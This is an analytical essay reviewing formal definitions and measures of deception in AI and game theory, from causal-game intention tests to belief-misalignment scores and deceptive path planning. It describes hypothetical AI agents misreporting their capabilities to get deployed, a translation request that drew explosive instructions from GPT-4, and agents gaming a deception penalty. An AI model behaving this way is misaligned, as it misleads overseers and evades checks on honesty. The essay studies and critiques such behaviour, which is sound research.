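To test the deceiver's intention, suppose the target never attacks, whatever the deceiver does. Being honest would then earn the deceiver 3 in every round, 2 for being left alone and 1 for doing what suits it, while always defending would still average 2.9. The deceiver would switch to honesty, so preventing an attack was its reason for always defending.

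The deceiver defends whether it is strong or weak, so its action doesn't respond to φ and it doesn't count as believing φ. All three conditions hold, and the deceiver deceives the target in every round in which it is weak.

The same intention test excludes Shkolnikov's coin-flipping machine, because the machine would flip its coins the same way if the user were certain to believe it.

### The noisy message and the mistaken umpire

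Ward and colleagues check the definition against two accidents. In the first, a submarine sends another submarine the correct location of a minefield, but noise distorts the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. The first submarine wanted to influence where the second one went, but not to send it the wrong way, so condition 1 fails. The estate agent's garbled message is the same kind of case.

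In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate calls a ball "in" when it was out. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, and the player does. But the umpire would have called "out" if they had seen that the ball was out, so they believed their call. Condition 3 therefore fails, as it does for the estate agent who is sincerely mistaken about the renovation.

The submarine verdict relies on an extra clause in the definition of intention, by which an agent intends "the best possible outcome" of whatever it influences. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, later found that this notion, which comes from work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, gives the wrong results. Their example is a video recommendation algorithm that earns reward when the user watches. It keeps her watching with addictive content, but it earns even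 more when she occasionally falls asleep with the app running. Under the best-outcome clause, the algorithm intends her to watch in the cases where she falls asleep, which it can't influence, but not in the cases where the addictive content keeps her watching.

The clause would cause the same problem for deception. Suppose the estate agent's lie about the parquet leads most customers to pay the asking price and a few to bid above it. A higher bid is the best outcome for him, so under the clause he didn't intend the decision of a customer who believed him and paid the asking price, and by condition 1 he didn't deceive her.

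The 2024 definition drops the clause. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent if it were certain to produce the same outcome. Refinements cover agents that act for several reasons at once and outcomes that an agent intends only in some circumstances. A spy who signals to enemy submarines to lure them into a minefield intends them to go there. If the signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that.

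Under the refinement about circumstances, the deceiver in the war game intends to avoid an attack only in the rounds when it is weak, which are exactly the rounds in which it deceives. The target never attacks a strong deceiver that defends, so only the weak rounds matter. Ruling out an attack in those rounds alone raises the honest policy's average from 2.8 to 3.

### An earlier definition without belief or intention

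An earlier definition, in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), is based on the incentives that agents have at an equilibrium. It does not mention belief or intention, and it builds up in three steps.

1. The deceiver has an incentive to influence the target's decision if some worse policy of its own would have led to a different decision.
2. It has an incentive to signal a fact if that influence would disappear once the target could observe the fact directly.
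3. It has an incentive to deceive the target about the fact if, in addition, the target acts differently from how it would act if it observed the fact.

Deception here amounts to failing to convey a truth that would have changed the target's decision. The paper also proves that the target does best under a truthful policy, as long as the deceiver affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. The war game meets this condition, and the target loses 0.1 there.

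The 2022 definition covers more cases than the 2023 one. In one example, an AI predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault. It earns reward only for accuracy, so it reports coordinates too precise for the human operator to understand, and the operator has to guess. Under the 2022 definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive. Under the 2023 definition, it doesn't deceive, because the operator's guess doesn't affect its reward and so can't be its reason for choosing that report.

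In another example, an AI in a nuclear command system can deliver or withhold an intelligence report that it hasn't read. It always prefers that the human not launch. If an enemy attack is less likely than not, the human won't launch without further news, so the AI withholds the report. The 2022 definition counts this as an incentive to deceive. Ward and colleagues expected that a definition based on honesty, meaning reporting one's own beliefs accurately, would exclude the case, because the AI doesn't know what the report says.

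The 2023 definition doesn't seem to exclude this case. If the human were certain not to launch, delivering the report would be just as good for the AI, which is enough for intention under the 2024 wording. When an attack is coming, the human falsely accepts that none is. The AI doesn't believe that none is coming, at least if it would hold back the report whatever it knew. Ignorance satisfies condition 3, the weaker version of the believe-false condition, as it did for Michael and his bridge.

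The 2022 definition is better in one respect. The 2023 definition can apparently be met by an agent who did nothing to cause the false belief. Suppose a customer has read that a famous poet once lived in a flat. The story is false, and she would turn the flat down if she knew that. The estate agent has never heard the story. She finds the rent too high, so he lowers it, and she takes the flat. He intended her decision, since he wouldn't have lowered the rent if she had been certain to sign anyway. She has a false belief that he doesn't share. The case meets all three conditions of the 2023 definition, so under that definition he apparently deceived her about the poet by lowering the rent.

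The definition lacks an evidence condition. Ward and colleagues explain condition 2 by saying that the target "is in fact caused to have a false belief", but the condition itself doesn't require the deceiver to be the cause. Lower rent would still sway a customer who knew for certain that the poet had lived there, so lowering it doesn't signal anything about the poet. The signalling step in the 2022 definition would therefore have excluded this case.

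### What the deceiver believes

The behavioural definition of belief also has an odd consequence in the war game. The deceiver observes at the start of every round whether it is strong or weak, and it is strong in nine rounds out of ten. But it never counts as believing that it is strong or that it is weak, because it would defend in either case.

This doesn't change whether the war game counts as deception, but only because condition 3 doesn't require the deceiver to believe that φ is false. If it did, as the traditional definition does, a deceiver that always defends would not count as deceptive, and the definition would exclude its own main example.

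The consequence matters more when the deceiver is sincere. Suppose an estate agent tells every customer that the owner has recently renovated the flat, regardless of what the agent has heard. Today he mistakenly thinks it is true. He would have said it anyway, so by the behavioural test he doesn't believe it, and he deceives the customer. The umpire made the same kind of mistake but doesn't deceive the player.

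This result has some merit, because whether the estate agent was sincere made no difference to what he said, and Frankfurt called such indifference to the truth bullshit. But the test also treats a deceiver that knows it is weak the same as one that doesn't know, and an engineer would need to tell them apart to correct the behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* mentions a rival view, on which an agent believes a proposition only if some structure inside it reflects that proposition. On that view, the deceiver could believe it was strong without ever acting on that belief, but a tester would have to look inside the deceiver to find out.

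Ward and colleagues also treat belief as all or nothing. They equate it with what philosophers call acceptance, which roughly means acting as though one were certain. In the war game, the target accepts that the deceiver is strong, although it assigns this a probability of only 0.9. With these payoffs, any probability above 0.5 would have the same effect.

With other payoffs, the target can accept a proposition that it thinks is probably false. Suppose the target gets 10 instead of 1 for attacking a weak deceiver, and the deceiver still always defends. Attacking now earns the target 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, and sparing the deceiver earns 0.9, so the target attacks. It would also attack if it knew the deceiver was weak, but not if it knew the deceiver was strong. It therefore counts as "believing" that the deceiver is weak, even though it gives this a probability of only 0.1.

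Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is the relevant notion for agents that want to influence each other's behaviour. This is reasonable from the side of the deceiver, which only wants to avoid an attack, but less convincing from the target's side. A target that knows the odds and takes a good bet will still lose one time in ten, which isn't obviously the same as being fooled. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief might capture deception more precisely.

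### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends. According to their 2024 paper, it does reveal intention when the agent chooses the best available policy however someone changes its environment, and switches policies only for a strictly higher payoff. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can then fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. If so, the agent intended that outcome.

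One test of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. Researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level. Securing the coin did not change its behavior, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course in the same test.

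A test on the language model GPT-4 was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, because it behaved differently once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user's remark named one, in which case teaching the user was unintentional. Or it may have made the connection from the start, and the remark changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

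The remark was supposed to fix one outcome, but it also gave the model new information. In a mathematical model of a game, a researcher can fix the target's decision and leave everything else unchanged. When testing a language model through its prompt, a researcher has to make every change by adding or altering text, and the model may respond to that text for reasons other than the intended change.

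### Training agents not to deceive

In small games, a program can check the definition automatically. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote a check that goes through every setting, meaning every way that chance can turn out. In each one, it works out whether the deceiver intends the target's decision, what both agents believe about φ, and whether φ is true. A single setting that meets all the conditions makes the policy deceptive. (In their worked example, Sahbane and colleagues write that the deceiver does not believe it is weak. This must be a misprint for "strong", though by their definition it happens to be true as well.)

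They compared two ways of using the theory in training. The first, path-specific objectives, deletes the arrow from the deceiver's decision to the target's. In the war game, the deceiver then can't affect whether the target attacks, so it can only learn to do what suits it, which is the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

The second method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever training finds a better policy, the program runs the deception check and adopts the new policy only if it passes. In the war game, shielding also produces the honest policy. Without either method, the agent learns to always defend.

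A second game distinguishes the two methods. The deceiver sees a randomly chosen number (0, 1 or 2) that the target can't see. The deceiver reports a number, and the target bets on one. 90% of the time, the deceiver gains when the target bets correctly. The other 10% of the time, it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (or on 0, if the number is 2). An agent that has learned to deceive reports the truth except in that 10% of cases. The target still does best to follow the reports, because they are right 90% of the time.

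Shielding again leads to the honest policy, in which the deceiver always reports the true number. Path-specific objectives fail because the deceiver's only source of reward is the target's bet. Once the arrow is deleted, all reports get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing. Shielding rejects only policies that deceive, whereas deleting the arrow removes honest influence along with dishonest influence, so an agent trained this way can't learn to teach or persuade anyone.

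Shielding would be hard to apply outside toy games. It needs an honest policy to start from, and the program has to go through every setting, which may be impossible in a realistic problem. Sahbane and colleagues also kept the target's policy fixed and gave each agent only one move. Someone also has to choose φ in advance, and a check for lies about strength would not detect lies about anything else.

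### Extensions and applications

In an ordinary causal game, all agents know which game they are playing. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop this assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (multi-agent influence diagrams, the graphs that causal games build on). They give each agent its own model of the game, which includes what it thinks the others believe, what it thinks they believe about it, and so on.

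In one example, an AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its level to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The AI's payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and -1 if not. The human already knows the AI's capability level and is testing its honesty. But the AI believes that the human sees only the report and that the human wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system.

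In the game the AI thinks it is playing, always reporting low capabilities earns it 1, while honesty would earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the real game, always reporting low capabilities earns 0.8 and honesty would earn 1. When the AI's capabilities are high, it reports that they are low, but the human sees through the report and doesn't deploy it. The human has no false belief, so this is only an attempt at deception. A tester who analysed the AI's behaviour in the real game would find a policy that lowers its reward for no apparent reason. The policy makes sense only in the AI's mistaken model, so the intention test has to use that model.

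Shkolnikov proposes a related test for language models that report on their own stock trades. A model that has traded on insider information can keep its gains by denying the trade, while a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely admitting to one. If a model favours only the profitable falsehood, this is evidence that the advantage contributes to its choice. Shkolnikov adds that passing such a test doesn't show where the strategy came from, since the prompt or the training data may have supplied it. The definition in structural causal games doesn't depend on the strategy's origin.

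In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) use Ward and colleagues' definition, in the longer version from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, to decide which research needs special safeguards. They propose four risk levels for work on deceptive algorithms, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. A project falls under the scheme only if its system meets the definition. They chose this definition because researchers can test it by changing a system's inputs, and because it covers deception with true statements. They assess intent by asking whether producing the outcome is the reason for the system's architecture.

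However, their paraphrase of condition 3 changes its meaning. They say an algorithm doesn't operate as though φ is true if its behaviour "would differ if φ were actually true". In the war game, a weak deceiver that always defends would also defend if it were strong, so their version, read literally, would not count it as deceptive. A project that trained such an agent would then need none of the safeguards.

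## Deception measured by the listener's loss of accuracy or reward

Under the definition in structural causal games, an agent either deceives or does not. Some economists and machine-learning researchers instead measure how much the deceiver's message lowers the target's accuracy or reward. These measures need a baseline against which to compare the target's resulting belief or reward.

The example of the noisy neighbours shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose the customer arrives 80% sure that the flat is peaceful, when it isn't. The estate agent can keep quiet, hint that the street gets lively at weekends, or show her the last tenant's letters of complaint. A positive number in the last three columns of the table means that the customer ends up further from the truth than the baseline.

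| What he does | Her probability for "peaceful" | Baseline: her earlier belief | Baseline: her belief after the letters | Baseline: the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 0.8 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Hints | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Shows the letters | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.1 |

If we compare her final belief with her earlier one, his silence has no effect and his hint helps her. If we compare it with what she would have believed from the letters, both mislead her. If we compare it with the truth, we also count the small error she would have made even with the letters, for which he is hardly responsible.

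### Further from the truth than another message

The baseline in Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, is the belief that another available message would have produced. The deceiver knows the true state of the world, θ, and sends a message m. The target then has a belief μ(· | m), which assigns a probability to every possible state. The message m is deceptive if there is another message n, after which the target would give θ some chance, such that

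μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that assigns the true state zero probability. The belief after m is therefore a mixture of the belief after n and a completely wrong one.

Suppose the parquet is poor, and the estate agent can either say nothing about it or remark that it shines.

| | Poor (true) | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| After silence (n) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
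| After "it shines" (m) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The second row is an equal mix of the first row and certainty that the floor is good, so the remark is deceptive even though it is true. Equivalently, a message is deceptive if, compared with n, it lowers the odds of the true state against at least one other state and raises them against none. Here the odds of "poor" against "fair" stay at 1:1, while the odds of "poor" against "good" fall from 2:1 to 1:3.

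This ranks beliefs but doesn't score them, and it can't rank every pair. If the remark had left the customer at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the odds of "poor" would have risen against "fair" and fallen against "good", so neither the belief before the remark nor the one after it would count as further from the truth. With only two states, it can rank any two beliefs.

Sobel considered using the target's earlier belief as the baseline and rejected it. A customer might distrust estate agents so much that, whatever the agent says about a peaceful flat, her probability that it is peaceful drops from 0.5 to 0.2. If her earlier belief were the baseline, anything the agent said would count as deception. By Sobel's definition the agent doesn't deceive her, because no message would have left her better informed.

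The two baselines also give different results for the war game of Ward and colleagues, in which a weak deceiver defends and the target still believes with probability 0.9 that the deceiver is strong. The target's belief hasn't changed, so it has lost no accuracy relative to its earlier belief. But the target attacks whenever the deceiver retreats, so after a retreat it must think the deceiver is at least as likely to be weak as strong. Retreating would therefore have brought the target's belief closer to the truth, which makes defending deceptive by Sobel's definition. This verdict depends on what the target would believe after a retreat, which never happens when both sides play these policies.

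Under Sobel's demanding baseline, a deceiver who can prove the whole truth deceives the target by leaving her less than certain of it, however much she learns. For example, an estate agent who could hand over a full survey deceives the customer by omitting the page on door hinges, unless the modeller leaves hinges out of the possible states.

The same paper separates lying, deception and damage by how much one has to know about the target to identify each.

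- A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the true state. This requires only a shared language.
- Deception also requires a model of what the target will believe.
- A message does damage if another message would have led the target to a decision that was better for her. This requires knowing what she wants as well.

An inflated letter of recommendation is a lie, but it deceives nobody if every employer discounts it correctly. The US Federal Trade Commission counts a practice as deceptive only if it has a material effect on consumers, so its standard combines deception with harm. Sobel leaves harm out of the definition and treats it as a possible consequence of deception.

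How closely deception and damage are linked depends on the decision the target faces. Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, defines several distances from the truth and matches each to a class of targets who never do better, and sometimes do worse, with the more distant belief. The blend definition fits a customer who has to choose which product to buy when only one is right for her. For a customer deciding whether to buy at all, only the total probability of the states in which buying is a good idea matters. A much stricter definition covers targets with any preferences, but it counts one belief as closer to the truth only if it lies on the straight line between the other belief and the truth. A regulator who knows nothing about the customers can therefore be sure of potential harm in far fewer cases.

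One of Sobel's examples is an advertising campaign for Kellogg's Frosted Mini-Wheats. The advertisements cited a study in which children who ate the cereal were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The US Federal Trade Commission argued that this was misleading though not literally false, since half the children had shown no improvement. The alternative message would have been a complete description of the evidence, and the damage was that consumers bought too much cereal.

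### Reward lost by listening

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, turn the comparison into a number. Their baseline is the reward the target would have earned by acting on her prior beliefs, as if she had never met the deceiver. The formula, slightly simplified, is

Regret = Σₜ E[r(s, aₜ) | she acts on bₜ] − Σₜ E[r(s, aₜ) | she acts on b₀]

The true state is s, the listener's reward is r, and aₜ is her action at step t. Her prior belief is b₀, and bₜ is her belief at step t, given what she has heard so far. E denotes expected value.

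The sign of the printed formula conflicts with the text. The formula takes the listener's reward after listening and subtracts the reward she would have earned alone, so the regret is negative when listening reduces her reward. But the text calls the speaker deceptive if the regret is positive and altruistic if it is negative. The text also says that deception reduces the target's reward, so the subtraction should presumably go the other way. Below, "loss" means the reward the listener would have earned alone minus the reward she earns after listening.

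The measure doesn't depend on whether the deceiver's statements are true. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases that show why. In one, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. In the other, a seller falsely says that a small house is big, and the buyer correctly infers that it has many bedrooms.

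To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the buyer needs four bedrooms. Visiting a house that has them is worth 3 to her, visiting one that doesn't costs her 2, and staying at home is worth 0, so she goes if her probability of four bedrooms is above 0.4. She starts at 0.3. She thinks that 80% of four-bedroom houses have many bathrooms, compared with 20% of other houses, and that the same percentages are big. If she believes either remark, her probability of four bedrooms rises to

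(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

and she goes to the viewing. The table shows how far her probabilities are from the truth before and after each remark.

| | True remark: many bathrooms | False remark: big house |
|---|---|---|
| Error about bedrooms | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.70 → 0.37 |
| Error about the feature mentioned | 0.62 → 0 | 0.38 → 1 |
| Total error | 0.92 → 0.63 | 1.08 → 1.37 |
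| Reward | 0 → −2 | 0 → 3 |

Measured by reward, the honest seller deceived the buyer, who lost 2, and the liar was altruistic. Measuring only the accuracy of her beliefs about bedrooms gives the same result, since the true remark made them less accurate and the false one made them more accurate. But measuring her total error gives the opposite result, because she also learned something true about the bathrooms from the honest seller and came to believe something false about the size from the liar.

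Abdulhai and colleagues allow for this by letting the reward be what the target earns in the task, the accuracy of her beliefs, or a combination. They end their 2024 paper by asking, without answering, whether it is deceptive to make the target's beliefs slightly less accurate overall but more accurate on the points that matter for her decision.

With any of these rewards, silence counts as neutral if it doesn't change the target's beliefs. In the noisy neighbours case, the customer acts on the belief she arrived with, so her measured loss is zero, even though she may sign a lease she would have refused if she had known about the noise.

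### Belief misalignment

The 2025 paper by Abdulhai and colleagues measures beliefs instead of reward, in conversations between two language models. The world consists of yes-or-no features, such as whether a house has a garage. At each turn, the deceiver can tell the truth about a feature, lie about it or leave it out.

The formal model assumes a naive listener, who takes any statement about a feature to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If the seller says that there is a garage and the buyer's probability for one was b, it becomes

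(1 − ε)b / [(1 − ε)b + ε(1 − b)]

With ε = 0.1, a buyer who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.9. A buyer who starts at 0.2 moves to about 0.69.

Let f be the list of correct answers, with 1 for each feature the house has and 0 for each it lacks, and let n be the number of things the deceiver says. Belief misalignment is

(‖f − bₙ‖ − ‖f − b₀‖) / n

The bars denote the sum of the gaps across features. The paper describes the measure as how far the target's beliefs diverge from the truth, but the formula gives the change in that divergence relative to the target's earlier belief, averaged over the deceiver's turns. If the target starts out wrong and stays equally wrong, the score is zero.

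A naive buyer starts at 0.5 on both the garage and the basement, so her total gap is 1. The seller makes one statement about each.

1. He truthfully says that there is a basement. Her probability for a basement rises to 0.9, and her total gap falls to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.
2. He falsely says that there is a garage. Her probability for a garage rises to 0.9, and her total gap rises to 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

The lie and the truth cancel out, returning her gap to where it started, so the misalignment is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The paper also uses the score as a penalty in training, so an agent could learn to offset each useful lie with an unimportant truth. It could also lower its penalty by talking more, since dividing by n makes the same lie count for a tenth as much in a conversation of ten turns as in a single remark.

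The paper compares this measure with four others. Another language model acts as judge for the first three.

- **Deception count** is the share of the deceiver's utterances that the judge considers deceptive.
- **Deception rating** is the judge's average rating of the utterances, from 1 to 5.
- **Falsehood count** is the share of utterances that the judge says give false information.
- **Deceptive regret** is the average size of the change in the target's beliefs from one turn to the next.

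The 2025 paper attributes deceptive regret to the 2024 work, but its measure is different. The 2024 regret compares the listener's rewards before and after the exchange, while the 2025 version adds up how far the listener's beliefs move, in any direction. The 2025 version therefore can't distinguish teaching from deceiving. In the two-statement conversation, for example, it can't distinguish a seller who is honest throughout from one who is dishonest throughout.

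| The seller's two statements | Belief misalignment | Deceptive regret (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| One true, one false | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both false | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give an example. A buyer wrongly thinks that a house has a garage and a basement, and an honest seller corrects both mistakes. They calculate a deceptive regret of 2, which is high for this task, and a misalignment of −0.667. (They average over three changes of belief, though the seller speaks only twice. Dividing by two would make the misalignment −1.)

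The advantage of looking at beliefs is clearest when the deceiver never says anything false. In another example, a customer wants a laptop with a touchscreen, and the support agent talks about a "responsive panel" and a "fluid workflow". By the end, the customer believes the laptop has all five features he wanted, when it has only two. The deception count is zero, but the reported misalignment is 0.6. This seems to be the share of features he is wrong about at the end, three out of five, which would make the truth the baseline. Over the agent's seven replies, the formula couldn't give a raw score above 3/7, or about 0.43.

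Their example of deception by omission works less well. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children, and the misalignment is 0.25, which they attribute to false beliefs that the omissions gave the donor. But in their list of beliefs, the donor already thought at the start that the charity had helped 100 children, and this error adds nothing to the score because it never changes. The score comes from two other beliefs. The donor comes to think that the charity has high administrative costs, which is false in this example and makes the charity look worse, and stops believing in a planned community kitchen that the worker has truthfully described at length. Sobel's baseline would detect the omission itself if the donor would have believed the worker's admission.

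### Loss against a target that reasons more deeply

A target may lose reward because it can't imagine what its opponent is doing. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that differ in how many layers of theory of mind they can handle. Agents at the lowest level don't model anyone. An agent one level up models its opponent as a lowest-level agent, and an agent at the next level models an opponent that is modelling it. An agent can't represent an opponent that reasons at its own level or above, so an opponent at a higher level can exploit it.

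They consider a policy deceptive if

1. it pays the deceiver at least as well as any other policy;
2. for part of the game, the target thinks that some other type of opponent is at least as likely as the deceiver's true type; and
3. the target loses reward as a result.

The loss is measured as the target's expected reward minus what it would have expected if it could reason one level deeper than the deceiver and so see through the bluff. Losses are therefore negative, as in the printed formula for the 2024 regret. Because the baseline is a version of the target that reasons more deeply, the measure can show a loss even when the target does better than it would have done alone.

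But the target can't calculate what a cleverer version of itself would have earned, so Alon and colleagues estimate its loss as the reward it receives minus the reward it expected. This is closer to a measure of disappointment, so a target that expects little will have only a small estimated loss, however much it could have won by seeing through the deception.

Their main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, the sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver knows that there are two kinds of sender. Some choose their offers at random, and others start low but offer more after a refusal, up to a limit. The receiver therefore gains by refusing low offers from the second kind. Refusing a random sender does not improve later offers, so the best response is to accept every offer from that sender.

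A deeper-reasoning sender pretends to be random by opening with a fairly high offer, which the other kind of sender would be very unlikely to make. It then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so a run of low ones is no evidence against randomness. If the receiver expects 0.5 per round and gets 0.2, its estimated loss is 0.3 per round. Counting falsehoods would miss this deception because the sender makes no statements.

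The ℵ-IPOMDP framework by Alon and colleagues lets a receiver detect that something is wrong without identifying what. Its name combines the Hebrew letter aleph with the abbreviation for a standard model of agents that reason about each other under uncertainty. The receiver runs two checks for every type of opponent it can model.

- Does the opponent's behaviour look typical of that type? For a random sender, the receiver can compare how often each offer appears with how often it should. Where each offer depends on earlier ones, it can use the file-compression program gzip. It compares how far the real sequence shrinks with how far simulated sequences do, and a long run of identical offers shrinks too much.
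- Is the receiver's total reward within the range that simulated games against that type produce?

A type that fails either check is ruled out for the rest of the game. Once every type has failed, the receiver stops planning around its beliefs and refuses all further offers, even though this costs it money too. In a zero-sum game, it instead chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

The threat works even against a sender that knows exactly how the checks work. To avoid triggering them, the sender has to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total plausible, which narrows the gap between their earnings. But strict settings also make the receiver reject senders that really are random, which lowers the receiver's reward.

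The checks detect opponents that the receiver has no model of, whether or not they are deceptive, so an honest sender with an unfamiliar style of play would also fail them. A sender can even fail the reward check because the receiver is doing better than expected, although Alon and colleagues note that one could set the check to respond only to losses.

### Luck, harmless lies and the assumed listener

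All of these measures risk counting bad luck as deception. Suppose nine in ten roofs of a certain age last another decade, and an honest surveyor tells a buyer so. The buyer raises her probability that her roof will last from 0.5 to 0.9, but it fails that winter. Her belief has moved away from the truth and she has lost money, so the surveyor scores as a deceiver on both belief misalignment and the 2024 regret measure.

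Averaging the score over many buyers clears the surveyor of deception, but it also clears a liar. For every ten buyers the surveyor advises, nine end up with beliefs 0.4 closer to the truth and one with beliefs 0.4 further away, so their distance from the truth changes by −0.32 on average. An estate agent who knows which roofs will fail could give every buyer the same 90% assurance. His buyers would end up with the same beliefs about the same roofs, so his average would also be −0.32.

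Sobel's baseline separates the estate agent from the surveyor, because the agent could have told the tenth buyer that her roof would fail, while the surveyor had nothing better to say. Sobel also counts the target's beliefs as accurate if they match the deceiver's information, so the estate agent who sincerely believes in the renovation doesn't deceive his customer. For messages that may arrive garbled, Sobel suggests using the belief that the deceiver would expect to produce, averaged over the messages the target might receive. Under this rule, the estate agent whose message lost the word "not" probably doesn't count as deceiving. But a tester who uses Sobel's definition has to find out what the deceiver knew, which is one of the difficulties that measuring the target's loss seemed to avoid.

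The opposite problem is deception that doesn't affect the listener's reward. If the customer would have taken the flat whatever the floor was like, the lie about the parquet doesn't change her reward, and a measure of task reward gives it zero. Abdulhai and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that a carefully chosen reward function can capture white lies. A reward function that includes accurate beliefs would do this, but then whether the lie counts depends on the choice of reward function, and two testers could choose differently. Sobel's definition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reward.

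The scores also depend on which listener is assumed. If a seller describes every flat as "stunning", a naive listener will be misled each time, while an experienced buyer will ignore the word. The Federal Trade Commission judges a message by its effect on a consumer who acts reasonably, but Sobel points out that a reasonable consumer might be credulous, fully rational or something in between. Sobel's own definition uses the interpretation the deceiver expects the target to make. Under that definition, a seller who wrongly expects to be believed can deceive a buyer who isn't fooled, so the success condition no longer depends on the buyer's actual beliefs.

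Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) concede that belief misalignment could overstate deception if the target reads too much into small cues, and understate it if she resists changing her mind, but they say the targets in their experiments are rational. However, a language model estimates the target's beliefs from the conversation, and its mistakes affect the deceiver's score. In the example of the honest seller, the seller truthfully says that the neighbourhood is quiet, and the buyer answers that she would prefer one that isn't. One of the model's later estimates is that she believes the neighbourhood isn't quiet, perhaps because the model mistook her preference for a belief.

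## Deceiving an observer about an agent's goal

A moving agent can mislead an observer through its route without saying anything, just as the sender in the ultimatum game misled the receiver through its offers. The observer watches the agent and tries to work out where it is going, and the agent plans its path so that she can't. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina give the example of a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an enemy waits to learn which one before sending an assassin.

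### Inferring a goal from a path

Computer scientists call the observer's task goal recognition. She starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(g | path) = P(path | g) · P(g) / Σ P(path | g′) · P(g′)

The sum runs over all the goals on her list. To apply the rule, she needs P(path | g), the probability that an agent heading for g would take this path. The usual assumption is that agents prefer efficient routes, so the more distance a path wastes, the less likely it is.

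Suppose a cash van is going to a bank two blocks west and four blocks north of its depot. A robber thinks it is equally likely to be going to a jeweller's two blocks east and four blocks north. She also thinks that each wasted block halves the likelihood of a route. The van drives one block east. The bank is now seven blocks away, so the whole trip there would take eight blocks instead of six, and two wasted blocks give a relative likelihood of 1/4. The jeweller's is five blocks away, so a van going there would have wasted nothing, and its relative likelihood is 1. The probability of the bank is

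(1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 0.2

The table shows the probability she gives the bank along four routes that all end there.

| Route | Length in blocks | After 1 block | After 4 blocks | 1 block from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, then north | 6 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| North, then west | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| One block east, north, then west | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| East, north past the jeweller's, then west | 10 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

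Driving north first keeps the observer at even odds about the van's destination for four blocks and adds no distance. Making her think the jeweller's is more likely takes a detour of at least two blocks.

The blocks already driven count equally against both goals, so they cancel, and only the van's starting point and current position affect the probabilities. Masters and Sardina use this to calculate the probabilities for a whole map in advance. But it also means that the modelled observer ignores the route the van took. On the last route, the van drives past the jeweller's without stopping, and a block later she still gives the jeweller's a probability of 0.8. Masters and Sardina point out that a human observer would rule it out immediately.

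### Hiding the goal and showing a false one

Masters and Sardina use a distinction from military theory between dissimulation (hiding the real) and simulation (showing the false). They call a step truthful if the true goal is more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise.

Every deceptive step involves dissimulation, measured by the entropy of the observer's probabilities for the possible goals, −Σ p log₂ p. (The original paper omits the minus sign.) Entropy is highest when the observer considers all the goals equally likely. A deceptive step also involves simulation if a false goal is strictly more probable than the true one, and the gap between the two probabilities measures the strength of the simulation.

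When the van drives north first, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two goals, and there is no simulation. On the third route, the robber assigns the bank a probability of 0.2, so the entropy falls to 0.72 bits while the simulation score rises to 0.6. Entropy doesn't indicate whether she has been misled, since it is about 0.3 bits whether she assigns the bank a probability of 0.94 or 0.06.

No route can keep its goal hidden to the very end. Masters and Sardina give a formula for the distance from the true goal within which every step is truthful. For the van, it is

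(bank to jeweller's + depot to bank − depot to jeweller's) / 2 = (4 + 6 − 6) / 2 = 2 blocks

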